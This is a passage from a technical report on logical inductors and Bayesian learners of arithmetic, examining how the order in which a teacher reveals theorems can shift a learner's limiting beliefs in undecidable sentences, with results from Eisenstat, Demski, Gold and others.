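The list of traders, their weights and the limits on gains and losses are the same for every deductive process. The only requirement on the process is that some plausible world still makes x true, and an honest teacher never rules out all such worlds when x is undecidable. The floor therefore holds for every order, even if the teacher chooses the order while watching the prices or withholds some theorems.

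The floor also holds on every day from day 10 on, not just in the limit, because the contradiction would arise on the day the trader completed its purchase. By comparison, thirteen of the pushes described earlier lower a conditioning learner's belief from 1/2 to 1/8193, which is below this floor. Not every logical inductor has this daily protection, because changing an inductor's prices on finitely many days, even to 0, leaves it a logical inductor.

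If the eleventh trader does the same with shares of not-x, the limiting belief in not-x is at least 1/12289. The limiting belief in x must then lie between about 0.00016 and 0.99992.

The floor depends heavily on the trader's strategy. The trader that buys at 50 cents, 25 cents and so on would need more than 6,000 shares to reach the cap, and would buy the last of them only when the price was about 10^(−1850). The trader with a single threshold does much better because its threshold matches its place on the list. A program can use its own code to search the list for itself, stay inactive until it finds its position, and then set its threshold, so such a trader will appear somewhere on the list even if nobody puts it there by hand. But its position might be in the millions, and each step down the list roughly halves the floor.

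### Protecting many sentences at once

A single trader can keep the limiting prices of infinitely many sentences above zero. Consider the claims that PA is consistent, that PA with this claim added is consistent, and so on. These claims are all true of the natural numbers, so the theorems always leave a plausible world in which all of them are true. Suppose the tenth trader buys up to 6,145 shares in total, choosing whichever of these claims are cheap enough. All its shares are worth $1 in that world, so the same calculation gives every claim a limiting price of at least 1/6145.

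This argument adapts Garrabrant and colleagues' proof of uniform non-dogmatism. If a program can list a set of sentences that are jointly consistent with PA, then there is a positive number that none of their limiting probabilities falls below. In LIA, that number can be the same for every order. But Eisenstat's prior can give only finitely many sentences a weight above any given positive level.

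A tenth trader can also give LIA an Occam bound with a known constant. It buys up to 6,145 shares of each sentence x at no more than 2^(−κ(x))/6145 dollars each, so it spends at most 2^(−κ(x)) dollars on x. No program can calculate κ(x), but the trader can use estimates that rise towards 2^(−κ(x)). Since no program is the beginning of another, the trader spends at most $1 over all sentences. The earlier calculation then shows that c can be 1/6145 for every order. For a sentence with κ(x) = 50, the floor is only about 1.4 × 10^(−19).

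None of these floors shows that a teacher can move LIA's limits at all. They only rule out the most extreme outcomes.

### Choosing a limit in advance

Sam Eisenstat has proved that the definition of a logical inductor places almost no constraint on the probabilities it converges to for any finite set of undecidable sentences. He states the theorem for universal inductors, which assign probabilities to statements about an endless string of bits instead of to sentences of arithmetic. For any probability distribution over such strings, any finite list of statements that each concern finitely many bits, and any margin above zero, there is a universal inductor whose limits for all the listed statements are within that margin of the distribution's probabilities. This means that the possible limits are dense in the weak topology.

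The result also holds for logical inductors over theories such as PA. One way to show this is to use the theorem from *Logical Induction* that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on extra axioms produces a logical inductor for the larger theory.

Eisenstat's proof adds one trader to LIA. The simplest case has one undecidable sentence x and a target a, any fraction strictly between 0 and 1. When the price of x is p, the added trader buys a − p shares, or sells if this number is negative. It counts at full weight and has no budget limit.

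Suppose the target is 0.9 and the price is 50 cents. The added trader buys 0.4 shares for 20 cents. If x is true, these shares are worth 40 cents, for a gain of 20 cents. If x is false, the trader loses 20 cents. The average of these two outcomes, with weight 0.9 on x and 0.1 on not-x, is a gain of 16 cents. In general, the average gain from a day's trade, weighted by the target, is

(a − p)²,

which is positive unless the price is exactly on target.

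As before, the combined gain of all the traders is less than $1, and the other traders' losses add up to at most $2. The added trader's total gain is therefore always less than $3, whether x is true or false. The weighted average of its gains must also be less than $3, so the squares (a − p)² add up to less than 3 over all days. It follows that the price can be 10 cents or more away from the target on fewer than 300 days, and 1 cent or more away on fewer than 30,000 days. The price must therefore converge to the target. (Eisenstat proves convergence by a slightly different argument, and these day counts are new here.)

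The resulting prices still form a logical inductor because the added trader can lose only a limited amount, even with an unlimited budget. Its average gain is never negative, and it gains less than $3 if x is true. With a target of 0.9, it must therefore lose less than 0.9 × 3 / 0.1, or $27, if x is false. This limits the other traders' gains too, so none of them exploits the market.

The other traders can keep the price off target only by betting against the added trader, and they can't do this forever because their budgets are limited. To control several sentences, Eisenstat divides the possibilities into finitely many mutually exclusive cases and assigns them positive targets that add up to 1. For PA, each case has to be consistent with the axioms. The limits then equal the targets.

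Eisenstat says that, to his knowledge, this was the first logical inductor with a known limiting probability for a particular independent sentence. Previous results gave only bounds on such limits, or relations between the limits of different sentences.

### What no designer can choose

The theorem covers any finite list of sentences, but a designer can't match every distribution on infinitely many sentences at once. Eisenstat shows that density fails in the strong topology, a stricter standard of closeness that also includes events involving infinitely many bits or sentences.

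His counterexample, put in terms of PA, uses a completion whose truth values no program could find, even if it could revise each answer finitely many times. The target distribution gives this completion probability 1, but every logical inductor's limiting beliefs give it probability 0.

To see why, suppose that some inductor's limiting beliefs gave the completion positive probability. Then conditioning on some finite list of the completion's truth values would give it a probability above 1/2. Any other sentence would be true in the completion if its conditional probability was above 1/2, and false if it was below. A program could approximate these conditional probabilities by running the inductor for longer and longer, and would have to revise its answer for each sentence only finitely many times. But the completion was chosen so that no program could do this.

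There are also too few logical inductors to produce every possible limit. In *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex*, Eisenstat asks whether mixing the limiting beliefs of two logical inductors always produces the limiting beliefs of another. According to a reply, it does not, because each inductor is the output of a program, so there are only as many inductors as whole numbers. If two inductors have limits of 0.3 and 0.8 for x, mixing them in every possible proportion would produce every real number from 0.3 to 0.8, and there are more of those than whole numbers. Most of these mixtures are therefore not the limits of any logical inductor. The reply leaves open whether mixtures in computable proportions are always the limits of one.

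The same counting argument applies to teachers. A deductive process must also be the output of a program, so even if a teacher tried every order on LIA, the limits for x would not include every number in an interval. They could still come arbitrarily close to every number in it, as fractions do.

### A learner that depends on which theorem came first

A small change to Eisenstat's construction, original to this report, produces a logical inductor whose limit depends strongly on order. Let t₁ and t₂ be two theorems of PA, and let x be the claim that PA is consistent. LIA already takes the deductive process as input, so the added trader can use it to check which theorem came first. The trader does nothing until the process reveals t₁ or t₂. From then on, its target for x is 0.9 if t₁ came first, and 0.1 if t₂ came first or both came on the same day.

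The trader's target never changes once it is set, so the earlier proof applies from that day on. The algorithm therefore produces a logical inductor for every order, whose limit for x is either 0.9 or 0.1. A teacher can change the learner's final belief in the consistency of PA from 90% to 10% just by swapping t₁ and t₂ on the first two days.

Because the two orders differ on only two days, both price sequences meet the definition under both orders. The definition does not rank 90% above 10%, and the theorems of PA never show that either price is wrong.

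One can also remove any effect of order on belief in x by setting the added trader's target to 0.5 in every case. The limiting belief in x is then 0.5 for every order, and the price is 10 cents or more away from that limit on fewer than 300 days. If the designer isn't sure that x is undecidable, the trader can stop as soon as the revealed theorems settle x. The value 0.5 comes from the designer, not from evidence. Order may still affect belief in other undecidable sentences, although any sentence that x implies must have a limit of at least 0.5.

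A third version shows that some algorithms have no floor that covers every order. If the process reveals t₁ on day m, the added trader then takes 1/(m+1) as its target for x. The limit is positive for every order, but it is 1/11 if a teacher delays t₁ until day 10 and 1/1000 if the delay lasts until day 999. The constant in the Occam bound must therefore shrink as the delay grows. The floor for LIA does not apply to this algorithm because the added trader has no budget. If x is true, the trader's losses are bounded only by about 3m dollars, so the bound on what other traders can gain from it also rises with the delay.

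| Learner | Limit for x if t₁ comes first | Limit for x if t₂ comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Target depends on which theorem comes first | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Target is always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIA with the tenth and eleventh traders described above | Unknown, between 0.00016 and 0.99992 | Unknown, between 0.00016 and 0.99992 |

### The designer and the teacher

Eisenstat's theorem shows that the designer of a logical inductor can choose almost any limiting belief in x. A teacher is given a finished algorithm and can choose only the order of the theorems. Depending on the algorithm, that order may have no effect on the limiting belief, or it may let the teacher choose between two values or among infinitely many. The density of the limits across all logical inductors does not imply that any one algorithm has different limits under different orders.

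The switch in the first example was deliberate, but plain LIA's list already includes similar traders. Some push the price toward 0.9 and others toward 0.1, and for some the target depends on which of t₁ and t₂ first traded close to $1. Unlike Eisenstat's added trader, they all have small weights and limited budgets.

A simplified market, made up for this report, shows how budgets limit such traders. Suppose that the only two traders aim for 0.9 and 0.1 and have equal weight. The price is then 50 cents, and the first trader buys 0.4 shares a day from the second. If x is false, the first trader loses 20 cents a day, and if x is true, the second does. The theorems never settle x, so both possibilities remain plausible, and LIA shuts down each trader's $1 copy after five days and its $10 copy after fifty. Copies with larger budgets last longer but have much less weight. A $10 copy has 1/512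 of the weight of a $1 copy, so other traders could easily outweigh it.

In plain LIA, no trader is sure to outlast all the others. The limit for x depends on which copies still have money, how much weight they have, and which acceptable prices LIA's search finds first. Proof order can affect which copies still have money, since even a one-day delay in revealing a theorem can permanently shut one down. But many other traders react to the same prices, and their reactions could cancel the effect of the shutdown. The results proved so far leave open both the possibility that each undecidable sentence has the same limit in plain LIA under all orders and the possibility that a teacher could move some of those limits across most of the permitted range.

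## Can a well-meaning teacher use order to convey truths that cannot be proved?

A teacher may know that an undecidable sentence is true. For example, anyone who accepts that the ordinary numbers satisfy PA's axioms must accept that PA is consistent. Suppose a teacher knows which sentences of arithmetic are true and wants the learner to believe them, but may assert only theorems. If the learner has a computable prior and conditions on what it hears, the teacher can succeed for every sentence at once. The same method works equally well for a teacher whose beliefs are false.

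### Steering every belief at once

Raising a learner's belief in one undecidable sentence can lower their belief in another, so the earlier method for driving belief in a single sentence to 1 is not enough here. The proof below, which is new to this report, deals with this problem. As before, it assumes that the prior gives positive probability to every sentence PA does not refute.

The teacher chooses a completion C and lists its sentences as c₁, c₂, c₃, …. Let xₙ be the sentence "c₁ and … and cₙ". The teacher uses theorems of the form "xₙ or t" to raise the learner's belief in x₁, then x₂, then x₃, and so on. The halving step in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that a suitable t always exists, so the teacher can shrink the weight on not-xₙ as far as necessary without removing any weight from xₙ.

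Careless pushing can backfire, as these invented weights show. (They are not scaled up to total 1.)

| Stage | c₁ and c₂ true | c₁ true, c₂ false | c₁ false | Belief in c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.01 | 99% |
| After careless pushes for x₂ | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 9% |
| After pushes for x₁ only | 0.001 | 0.989 | 0.00001 | 99.999% |
| After pushes for x₁, then x₂ | 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.00001 | 99% |

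The teacher must make c₁ safe before turning to c₂. Let s₁, s₂, s₃, … again be a list of all the theorems. At stage n, the teacher calculates w, the weight on the cases in which xₙ₊₁, sₙ and everything revealed so far are all true. The teacher pushes for xₙ until the weight on not-xₙ is at most w/2ⁿ, and then reveals sₙ.

The odds on xₙ are now at least 2ⁿ to 1. The pushes at the next stage never remove weight from xₙ₊₁, which implies xₙ, so they can't bring the odds on xₙ below that level. By the end of that stage, the odds on xₙ₊₁, and therefore on xₙ, are at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ to 1. Belief in every sentence of C therefore converges to 1, and the teacher still reveals every theorem.

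The proof uses only the fact that C is consistent with PA, so C could be the set of arithmetical truths or a completion in which PA is inconsistent. The learner can't tell which kind of teacher it has. Whatever finite list of theorems it has heard, some thorough order that begins with the same list leads to any other completion. (A learner with Eisenstat's prior is beyond the reach of both teachers, because *An Untrollable Mathematician* gives it an update whose limits are the same in every order.)

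### Why no program can produce the truthful order

No program can generate an order that leads the learner to all the truths of arithmetic. If one could, another program could simulate the learner and, after each theorem, guess that a sentence is true if the learner's belief in it is above 1/2. It would revise its guess about each sentence only finitely many times before settling on the right answer. A formula of arithmetic can express that the guess for a sentence is eventually always "true", so that formula would define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved is impossible.

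A truthful teacher therefore can't be a program. A program can list all the theorems, so the theorems alone contain no extra information about undecidable sentences, and that information must be in their order. Anyone with a record of the order and the code for the learner's prior could use the same simulation to recover the truth value of any sentence, but could never be sure that the latest guess was final.

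### Order as a code

A teacher and a learner who cooperate can use a much simpler method. They number the sentences of arithmetic and pair the theorems, s₂ with s₃, s₄ with s₅, and so on. The teacher reveals s₂ₙ before s₂ₙ₊₁ exactly when the nth sentence is true. Twenty theorems then convey ten truth values. A more efficient code could convey about 61, since twenty theorems have about 2⁶¹ possible orders.

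A learner that conditions only on the truth of the theorems can't read the code, because once it has heard both theorems in a pair, its beliefs are the same whichever came first. To read the code, it must also condition on the order and think that the teacher might be using the code.

For example, suppose the learner thinks the teacher is equally likely to be using the code or tossing a coin for each pair. The learner gives a sentence probability 1/2, then receives the signal for "true". That signal has probability 3/4 if the sentence is true and 1/4 if it is false, so the learner's probability for the sentence rises to 3/4.

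The learner can test the code on sentences that PA settles. After ten correct signals about sentences it had thought equally likely to be true or false, the odds that the teacher is using the code are 1,024 to 1. A signal about an undecidable sentence would then raise the learner's belief in that sentence from 1/2 to about 0.9995.

But every completion contains all of PA's theorems. A teacher who encodes a false completion passes all the same tests as one who encodes the truth, so the tests cannot change the odds between them. They only make the learner more confident that it is reading the code correctly.

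### Learning a language from examples

E. Mark Gold's work in 1967 started a field that studies a similar kind of teaching. *A Map of Update Constraints in Inductive Inference* (Kötzing and Palenta, 2014) describes the basic model. A language is a set of numbers that some program can list. The learner sees all the members of the set, and nothing else, one at a time. After each one, it guesses a program for the whole set. A learner that has seen only multiples of 4 might guess "multiples of 4" and switch to "even numbers" when it sees a 6. The learner succeeds if, for every order, it eventually settles on a correct guess.

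*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) calls Gold's results for arbitrary orders "drastically negative". For example, no learner can succeed both on every finite set and on the set of all numbers. A teacher can show 0 repeatedly until the learner guesses {0}, then show 0 and 1 until it guesses {0, 1}, and so on. The learner must eventually make each of these guesses, because it succeeds on every finite set. The teacher therefore eventually shows every number, but the learner never stops changing its guess.

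Gold also found that the difficulty disappears if the teacher's order must come from a primitive recursive program, in which the number of repetitions of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. The learner goes through a list of these programs and picks the first whose output matches everything seen so far. Every program that produces a different sequence eventually fails this test, so the learner settles on one that lists the right set.

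In Gold's result, the order helps the learner predict which examples are still to come. But a learner who has PA's axioms can already list the theorems, and knowing which program orders them doesn't show whether PA is consistent.

### Learners that ignore order

Kötzing and Palenta call a learner set-driven if its guess depends only on the set of examples it has seen so far. A learner who conditions on theorems has set-driven beliefs. If a set-driven learner succeeds under every order, it must end with the same guess under all of them. Otherwise, a teacher could alternate between two orders, as Carol did earlier, and keep the guess changing forever.

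A partially set-driven learner knows which examples it has seen and how many, counting repeats. *Learning Languages with Decidable Hypotheses* (2020) reports that one can convert any learner that sees the full sequence into a partially set-driven one without losing learning power. A 1990 theorem by Mark Fulk, on which Kötzing and Palenta build, shows that the conversion can also make the final guess the same under every order of the examples.

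The number of examples matters because it gives a learner time to compute. *Mapping Monotonic Restrictions in Inductive Inference* (2020) attributes the "immense weakness" of set-driven learners to a lack of "learning time". In one of its proofs, each example contains a program's code, and the learner changes its guess if that program stops within as many steps as the learner has seen examples. A set-driven learner has to keep giving the same answer while it sees only repeats.

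In Gold's model, a learner can ignore the order of examples and still learn just as much, because the set of examples determines the right answer. PA's theorems don't determine whether an undecidable sentence is true, so a teacher who can only reveal theorems can't convey any information about its truth to a learner whose final beliefs don't depend on the order of the theorems.

Teaching with sets instead of sequences fails for the same reason. *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation* (2026) connects Gold's model with machine teaching, in which the teacher assigns each language a finite set of examples. Two languages clash if each contains the other's teaching set. If teaching sets may contain only theorems of PA, any two completions of PA clash, because both contain every theorem.

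Negative examples would help a lot. *Learning from Informants* (2018) finds that also telling learners which items are not in the language makes up for what set-driven learners lack. For PA, a teacher who gave negative examples would have to report that 0 = 1 is not a theorem, which amounts to saying that PA is consistent.

The same goes for any claim that every number has some property a program can check. If the claim is false, PA can verify a counterexample and so refute it. A report that the claim's negation is not a theorem implies that the claim is true. A learner could infer every true claim of this kind from a complete and correct list of non-theorems, but a teacher who asserts only theorems can't tell the learner that a sentence is not a theorem.

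### Could a logical inductor learn the code?

The definition of a logical inductor requires the deductive process to be the output of a program. The order can therefore encode finitely many truths, because a program can have those truths written into it, but an order that encodes every truth falls outside the definition.

Suppose the teacher also uses such an order-code to signal each digit of π long before the process reveals it. If prices did not reflect these signals, a trader that could decode them efficiently would make unlimited profits by betting on the digits. A logical inductor must therefore learn to trust the code for digits. But a bet on the consistency of PA never pays out. A trader that follows the code for digits and bets against it on undecidable sentences earns the same confirmed profits as one that follows it throughout, so the definition of a logical inductor doesn't favour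 either trader.

An argument new to this report shows that LIA can still be made to respond somewhat to a code. LIA's accounting does not assume that a program produced the theorems, so we can also run LIA on an order that encodes a whole completion C. Suppose the designer lets the tenth trader see the order, and this trader buys up to 6,145 shares of sentences of the form "the first n coded values are all correct" whenever a share costs less than 1/6145 of a dollar.

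No theorem rules out C, and in C all these shares are worth $1. The earlier calculation of price floors applies, so each of these sentences has a limiting price of at least 1/6145. The limiting beliefs therefore give C itself a probability of at least 1/6145, or about 0.016%.

Under any order produced by a program, a logical inductor assigns probability zero to the set of all arithmetical truths. This follows from Eisenstat's argument about completions that no program can find by revising its answers. The tenth trader supports a false completion as much as a true one if the teacher encodes it, and in either case belief in an undecidable sentence never converges to 1.

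### Showing every case

A more natural way to teach an undecidable sentence might be to show many examples of it. The consistency of PA is the universal claim that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1. PA proves every individual case, so a thorough teacher will reveal that 0 doesn't code such a derivation, that 1 doesn't, and so on. People do become more confident in conjectures this way. In the forum discussion *Updating on the observations*, someone asks whether a logical inductor's confidence in, for example, the Collatz conjecture would go to 1 as it saw more and more cases.

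If a universal claim is undecidable, a logical inductor would not become certain of it. According to the reply in that discussion, the inductor can't rule out that it is reasoning about a structure with infinite elements, where the claim can fail even though every ordinary case holds.

If a learner updates by conditioning, the outcome depends on the prior. Suppose the learner knows that the universal claim implies each case, and gives the claim probability 0.2. If the prior probability that the first N cases are all true falls towards 0.5 as N grows, then belief in the claim rises towards 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, as the learner sees more cases. The other 0.3 of the 0.5 is the prior probability that every ordinary case holds but the universal claim fails.

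The Gaifman condition requires this missing weight to be zero. It states that

P(every n has the property) = the limit, as N grows, of P(0, 1, …, N all have the property).

A learner that meets the Gaifman condition and gives a universal claim positive probability becomes certain of it after seeing every case. But Hutter and colleagues show that the condition conflicts with the requirement to give positive probability to every sentence that could be true. For example, the sentence that combines a few basic axioms of arithmetic with "PA is inconsistent" is true in some structure. Yet the axioms imply, for each ordinary number, that it does not code a derivation of 0 = 1, so the Gaifman condition gives the sentence probability zero. The condition is compatible with a weaker version of the requirement.

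The Gaifman condition also requires more than any program can do. Suppose a learner has heard all the theorems about particular numbers. If numerals are the only names for objects, the condition makes the learner certain of every true claim that all numbers have a checkable property. Applying the condition again extends this certainty to true claims of the form "for every n there is an m", then to those with more alternating quantifiers, until the learner is certain of every truth of arithmetic. By Tarski's theorem, no program can approximate such beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues reject Hutter and colleagues' proposal for this reason, citing work by Will Sawin and Abram Demski.

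### Sawin and Demski's impossibility result

A learner with a more modest goal might try to become certain of just the true claims that every number has some checkable property. Logicians call these Π₁ claims, and the consistency of PA is one. The person who replied in the forum discussion first argued that nothing could do this, but later withdrew part of the argument. A program can easily do it for Π₁ claims alone by checking cases 1 to k and reporting a confidence of 1 − 1/k if it finds no counterexample.

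The problem arises with Π₂ claims, which state that for every n there is an m such that some checkable relation holds. One example is the twin prime conjecture, which states that beyond every number there is another pair of twin primes. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that if a learner meets some plausible coherence conditions and its confidence in true Π₁ claims goes to 1, it must end up assigning arbitrarily low probabilities to some short, true Π₂ claims. MIRI, which hosted the workshop where they found the result, published the abstract in *New report* (2014). A comment on *Some MIRI workshop stuff* gives a stronger version, in which some true Π₂ claim gets probability 0.

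The stronger version has a short proof, worked out here and possibly different from theirs. Let p₁, p₂, p₃, … be a program's successive estimates of the learner's limiting beliefs, which we assume are coherent and give every true Π₁ claim probability 1. Gödel's methods supply a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to

"for every n ≥ 1 there is a k > n such that pₖ(G) < 1/n".

This is a Π₂ claim.

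- Suppose G is false. Then for some particular n, every estimate after the nth gives G at least 1/n. That is a true Π₁ claim, so the learner is certain of it. It implies not-G, so the learner's limiting belief in G is 0. But the estimates for G never fall below 1/n after that point, which is a contradiction.
- So G is true. The estimates for G then fall below 1/n for every n, at arbitrarily late stages, and since they converge, their limit is 0.

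The learner is therefore certain that a true sentence is false. The result applies to any order a program can produce, because we can then estimate the limiting beliefs by running the learner. It does not conflict with the earlier example of the truthful teacher, because no program can produce that teacher's order. Logical inductors avoid the problem by never becoming certain about an undecidable sentence, including the true Π₁ ones.

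### Asserting the sentence outright

A teacher who is willing to assert more than theorems can simply announce an undecidable truth x as a new axiom. A learner who conditions then gives x probability 1 immediately, and no later theorem can change this. A logical inductor can take x into its deductive process, which makes it a learner for the larger theory, PA plus x. It can also keep its original prices and calculate conditional beliefs from them, by dividing the price of "φ and x" by the price of x. (If the prices are still incoherent and this gives more than 1, the conditional belief is 1.)

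The theorem on conditional beliefs in *Logical Induction* states that these conditional prices form a logical inductor over PA plus x, as long as x is consistent with PA. An example new to this report shows why. Suppose x costs 40 cents and "φ and x" costs 30 cents, so belief in φ given x is 0.75. A trader buys one share of "φ and x" and sells three-quarters of a share of x, at no net cost.

| World | Value of the trade |
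|---|---|
| x false | $0 |
| x true, φ true | gain of 25 cents |
| x true, φ false | loss of 75 cents |

This is the same as buying φ for 75 cents, with the bet called off if x is false. Any trader that could exploit the conditional prices could use such trades to exploit the original prices, which no efficient trader can do.

The conditional beliefs therefore converge to 1 for every consequence of PA plus x, including x itself. The theorem does not determine the limits for sentences that PA plus x leaves undecided, and the order of the theorems may still affect those limits.

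*Logical Inductors that trust their limits* (Garrabrant, 2016) gives an example of what such an axiom can change. The example is a logical inductor with an extra rule that sets all prices to 0 forever if the theorems ever contradict each other. The rule never takes effect, because PA is consistent, but the inductor's probability that PA is consistent stays below 1. The price of a simple logical truth goes to $1, while the inductor's expectation of that price's limit goes only to the probability it assigns to PA's consistency, say 0.8. Conditioning on PA's consistency raises the expectation to 1.

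A commenter on Garrabrant's post argues that conditioning on consistency should not change a logical inductor's expectations of its own prices on any future day that a program can calculate. If so, the new axiom changes beliefs about the limit without changing predictions about any finite stage. The argument is informal, and the commenter marked a step in a related argument as false.

Even a teacher who can add axioms can't give a logical inductor every truth of arithmetic, because no program can list them. The theorem on conditional beliefs also holds when the added axiom x is false. If the teacher announces that PA is inconsistent, the prices conditional on that claim form a logical inductor over PA plus the claim, and no theorem of PA will ever refute it. But the learner knows which claim it has taken on trust, so it can compare its beliefs given x with its beliefs given not-x to see which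 depend on the teacher's word.

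## Can a learner protect itself against a misleading order?

A learner who conditions on theorems ignores why the teacher chose to reveal each one. Demski reports that someone, whose name he had forgotten, suggested in a discussion at the research institute MIRI that the manipulation theorem is really about this neglect.

The suggestion came with a comparison to a ball pit. Suppose, for example, that the pit is equally likely to be half red or nine-tenths red. If someone pulls out ten balls without looking and all are red, the odds that it is nine-tenths red rise to about 357 to 1. If the person looks for red balls and shows only those, the odds should stay at 1 to 1, because either pit has plenty of red balls to find. Likewise, a learner who expects the teacher to present evidence against x should hardly react when it arrives, unless it is surprisingly strong. Demski had not found a good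 way to model this.

The essay *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* discusses a similar figure, a "clever arguer" hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. The arguer can say only true things but can leave some out. A thorough teacher can't leave out a theorem forever, but postponing it until after the learner has to act has the same effect on the learner's decision as leaving it out.

### Conditioning on the announcement

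When someone tells us something, we learn both that it is true and that they told us this rather than something else. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty*, which credits the point to Shafer (1985), holds that we should update on the second fact. To do so, we need some idea of the protocol, the rule that determines what we might be told.

In the Monty Hall puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host opens door 3, which is empty. Conditioning only on "the prize is not behind door 3" makes the other two doors equally likely. But suppose the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, choosing at random if there are two. The host then has to open door 3 if the prize is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time if the prize is behind door 1. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely as door 1 to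 have the prize.

Grunwald and Halpern (2003), in *Updating Probabilities*, examined when one can safely ignore the protocol. The condition, called coarsening at random, is that the chance of receiving a message is the same in every possibility in which the message is true. They show that this condition holds "rather infrequently".

The protocol can matter a great deal with theorems too. In an example made up for this report, x has probability 1/2, and the learner treats a thousand sentences t₁, …, t₁₀₀₀ as fair coin tosses. The teacher announces ten true sentences of the form "x implies t".

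- If the learner thinks that the teacher picked ten of the thousand blindly and all ten implications turned out to be true, belief in x falls to 1/1025, as it does for a learner who ignores the protocol.
- If the learner thinks that the teacher first found every true implication among the thousand and then chose ten of them at random, belief in x stays almost exactly at 1/2.

In the second case, about 500 of the implications are true if x is true, and all 1,000 are true if x is false. If x is true, any particular ten are about a thousand times less likely to all be true than if x is false. But if they are all true, the teacher is about a thousand times more likely to pick them, so the two effects cancel.

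So the learner's defence depends on how accurate its beliefs about the teacher's rule are. *Robust probability updating* (2016) develops an alternative to conditioning for people who don't know the rule, but it covers only cases with finitely many possible outcomes, and PA has infinitely many completions.

### Predicting the theorems in advance

A learner could also try to predict the theorems before they are revealed. Each theorem of the form "x implies t" multiplies the learner's odds on x by the probability it gave to the implication if x is true. If the learner was already nearly sure of the implication, its odds barely change. But it has to become sure quickly enough, as these three invented learners show.

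| Probability of the nth implication, given x and the earlier ones | Odds on x multiplied by, after 10 | After 1,000 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/1024 | about 10^(−301) | 0 |
| n/(n+1) | 1/11 | 1/1001 | 0 |
| 1 − 1/(n+1)² | 0.545 | 0.5005 | 1/2 |

The second learner's predictions keep improving, but its belief in x goes to 0. The third learner's odds never fall by more than half.

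In a follow-up post on predicting the teacher, Demski argues that no computable prior can behave like the third one when the teacher uses every theorem in turn as t. For a learner who hears the theorems themselves, this holds because a computable prior gives PA probability zero.

This teacher can follow a simple and quite predictable list. Even a learner with far more computing power than the teacher and an excellent sequence predictor built into its prior can't become certain fast enough. Demski concludes that a learner with this protection would have to give up computability, coherence, or a predictor that converges to certainty on every consistent pattern.

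The one remaining defence is for the learner to prove theorems before the teacher presents them, because a theorem it has already proved gives it nothing to update on. This works if the learner is fast enough to stay ahead while keeping to its own search order. If it stays ahead by rushing to prove whatever it expects the teacher to present next, the teacher is still choosing the order.

### How much of this is proved

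Demski presents his argument as a sketch, written for the learner who conditions on "PA proves t". One step is incomplete because it assumes that two events can happen together if each has positive probability, which is not always true. If the product of the factors stayed above zero, a random theory drawn from the prior would have a positive chance of containing every claim of the form "PA proves that x implies t". It also has a positive chance of containing x. Demski combines the two to get a theory that contains all of PA's theorems, which would be impossible.

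The following repair is new to this report. Suppose the learner assigns positive probability, given that PA doesn't refute x, to all those claims being true together, one for each theorem t. After it has heard enough of them, the probability that they are all true exceeds 3/4. For any sentence s, consider the learner's probability for "PA proves that x implies s", still given that PA doesn't refute x.

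- If s is a theorem, this probability is above 3/4.
- If s is refutable, then "PA proves that x implies not-s" has a probability above 3/4. Both claims can't hold unless PA refutes x, so the probability for s is below 1/4.

A program could use these probabilities to separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which is impossible. So Demski's conclusion is correct for the learner he had in mind, as long as that learner thinks PA might refute x. Neither version of the argument applies to a learner who conditions on the announcement itself.

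### Stability without suspicion

Eisenstat's learner conditions on announcements. *An Untrollable Mathematician* presents his prior as the answer to a question Demski had left open, whether some extra information could save a learner from manipulation. The extra information is each sentence's position in the sequence. The learner assumes that a fixed random process produces the announcements and never revises that assumption, so it doesn't use the positions to detect that the teacher is being selective.

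Suppose that sentences of the form "x implies t" have a total weight of 0.001 in the learner's prior, and that the teacher announces a thousand of them in a row. If every sentence has the same weight as its negation, Eisenstat's learner still gives a probability of at most about 0.002 that the next announcement will have this form. At least half the total weight always remains consistent with the announcements, so rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1 can at most double a probability. Someone who predicted by counting past announcements might instead be 99.9% sure that the next one will have this form.

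A commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* calls this way out "a bit cheaty". The commenter compares the learner to a person who believes that a pile contains many red blocks and never begins to expect blue, even after seeing one blue block after another. If the learner worked out that the teacher would never announce x or not-x, it would no longer have a reason for the lower bound on its belief in x.

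This conflict arises in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, which attempts to combine such a prior with sequence prediction. The prior is computable because x or not-x is almost certain to turn up within a known time, but a good sequence predictor might predict that neither will turn up for an astronomically long time, if ever. The post says the conflict must be resolved but doesn't say how.

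### What a listener can't believe about a speaker

In a 2020 post on filtered evidence, Demski argued that the conflict is much more general. He considered a listener who hears a speaker make one claim after another, and argued that the listener cannot have all of these properties:

- A program can calculate its beliefs.
- Its probabilities for a sentence and its negation never add up to more than 1.
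- It is certain that whatever the speaker claims is true.
- For any set of sentences that a program can list, it gives some probability to the speaker listing exactly that set.

The reason is again recursive inseparability. One possible speaker recites the theorems of PA in an order that a program can produce. If the real speaker does this, the listener eventually becomes more than 3/4 sure of it. From then on, the listener must give every theorem a probability above 3/4, because it trusts the speaker and expects to hear every theorem in time. Its beliefs would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

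This difficulty arises even when the speaker is predictable. Demski stressed in the discussion that the listener may have a perfect model of the speaker among its hypotheses. It may know exactly what the speaker will say tomorrow, but no program can work out everything the speaker will ever say. Eisenstat's learner avoids the contradiction by giving up the fourth property. It gives probability zero to a speaker who lists only the theorems of PA, even though its actual speaker does this.

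*The impossibility of rationally analyzing partisan news*, a reply to Demski's post, describes an everyday case in which two camps of news sources each include some reliable reporters who accurately report a filtered selection of the facts. Anyone persuaded by one camp will believe most of its sources and disbelieve most of the other camp's, so opinions about the facts and about the sources depend on each other. A learner of arithmetic has an easier problem, since it can trust every theorem and needs to worry only about how the theorems it sees were selected.

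### Misleading oneself

Demski worried mainly about misleading orders that come from the learner's own theorem-prover. Being faster doesn't help in that case, because the learner can't get ahead of its own prover. Demski asks which principles a learner should follow in deciding what to prove next, and leaves the question open.

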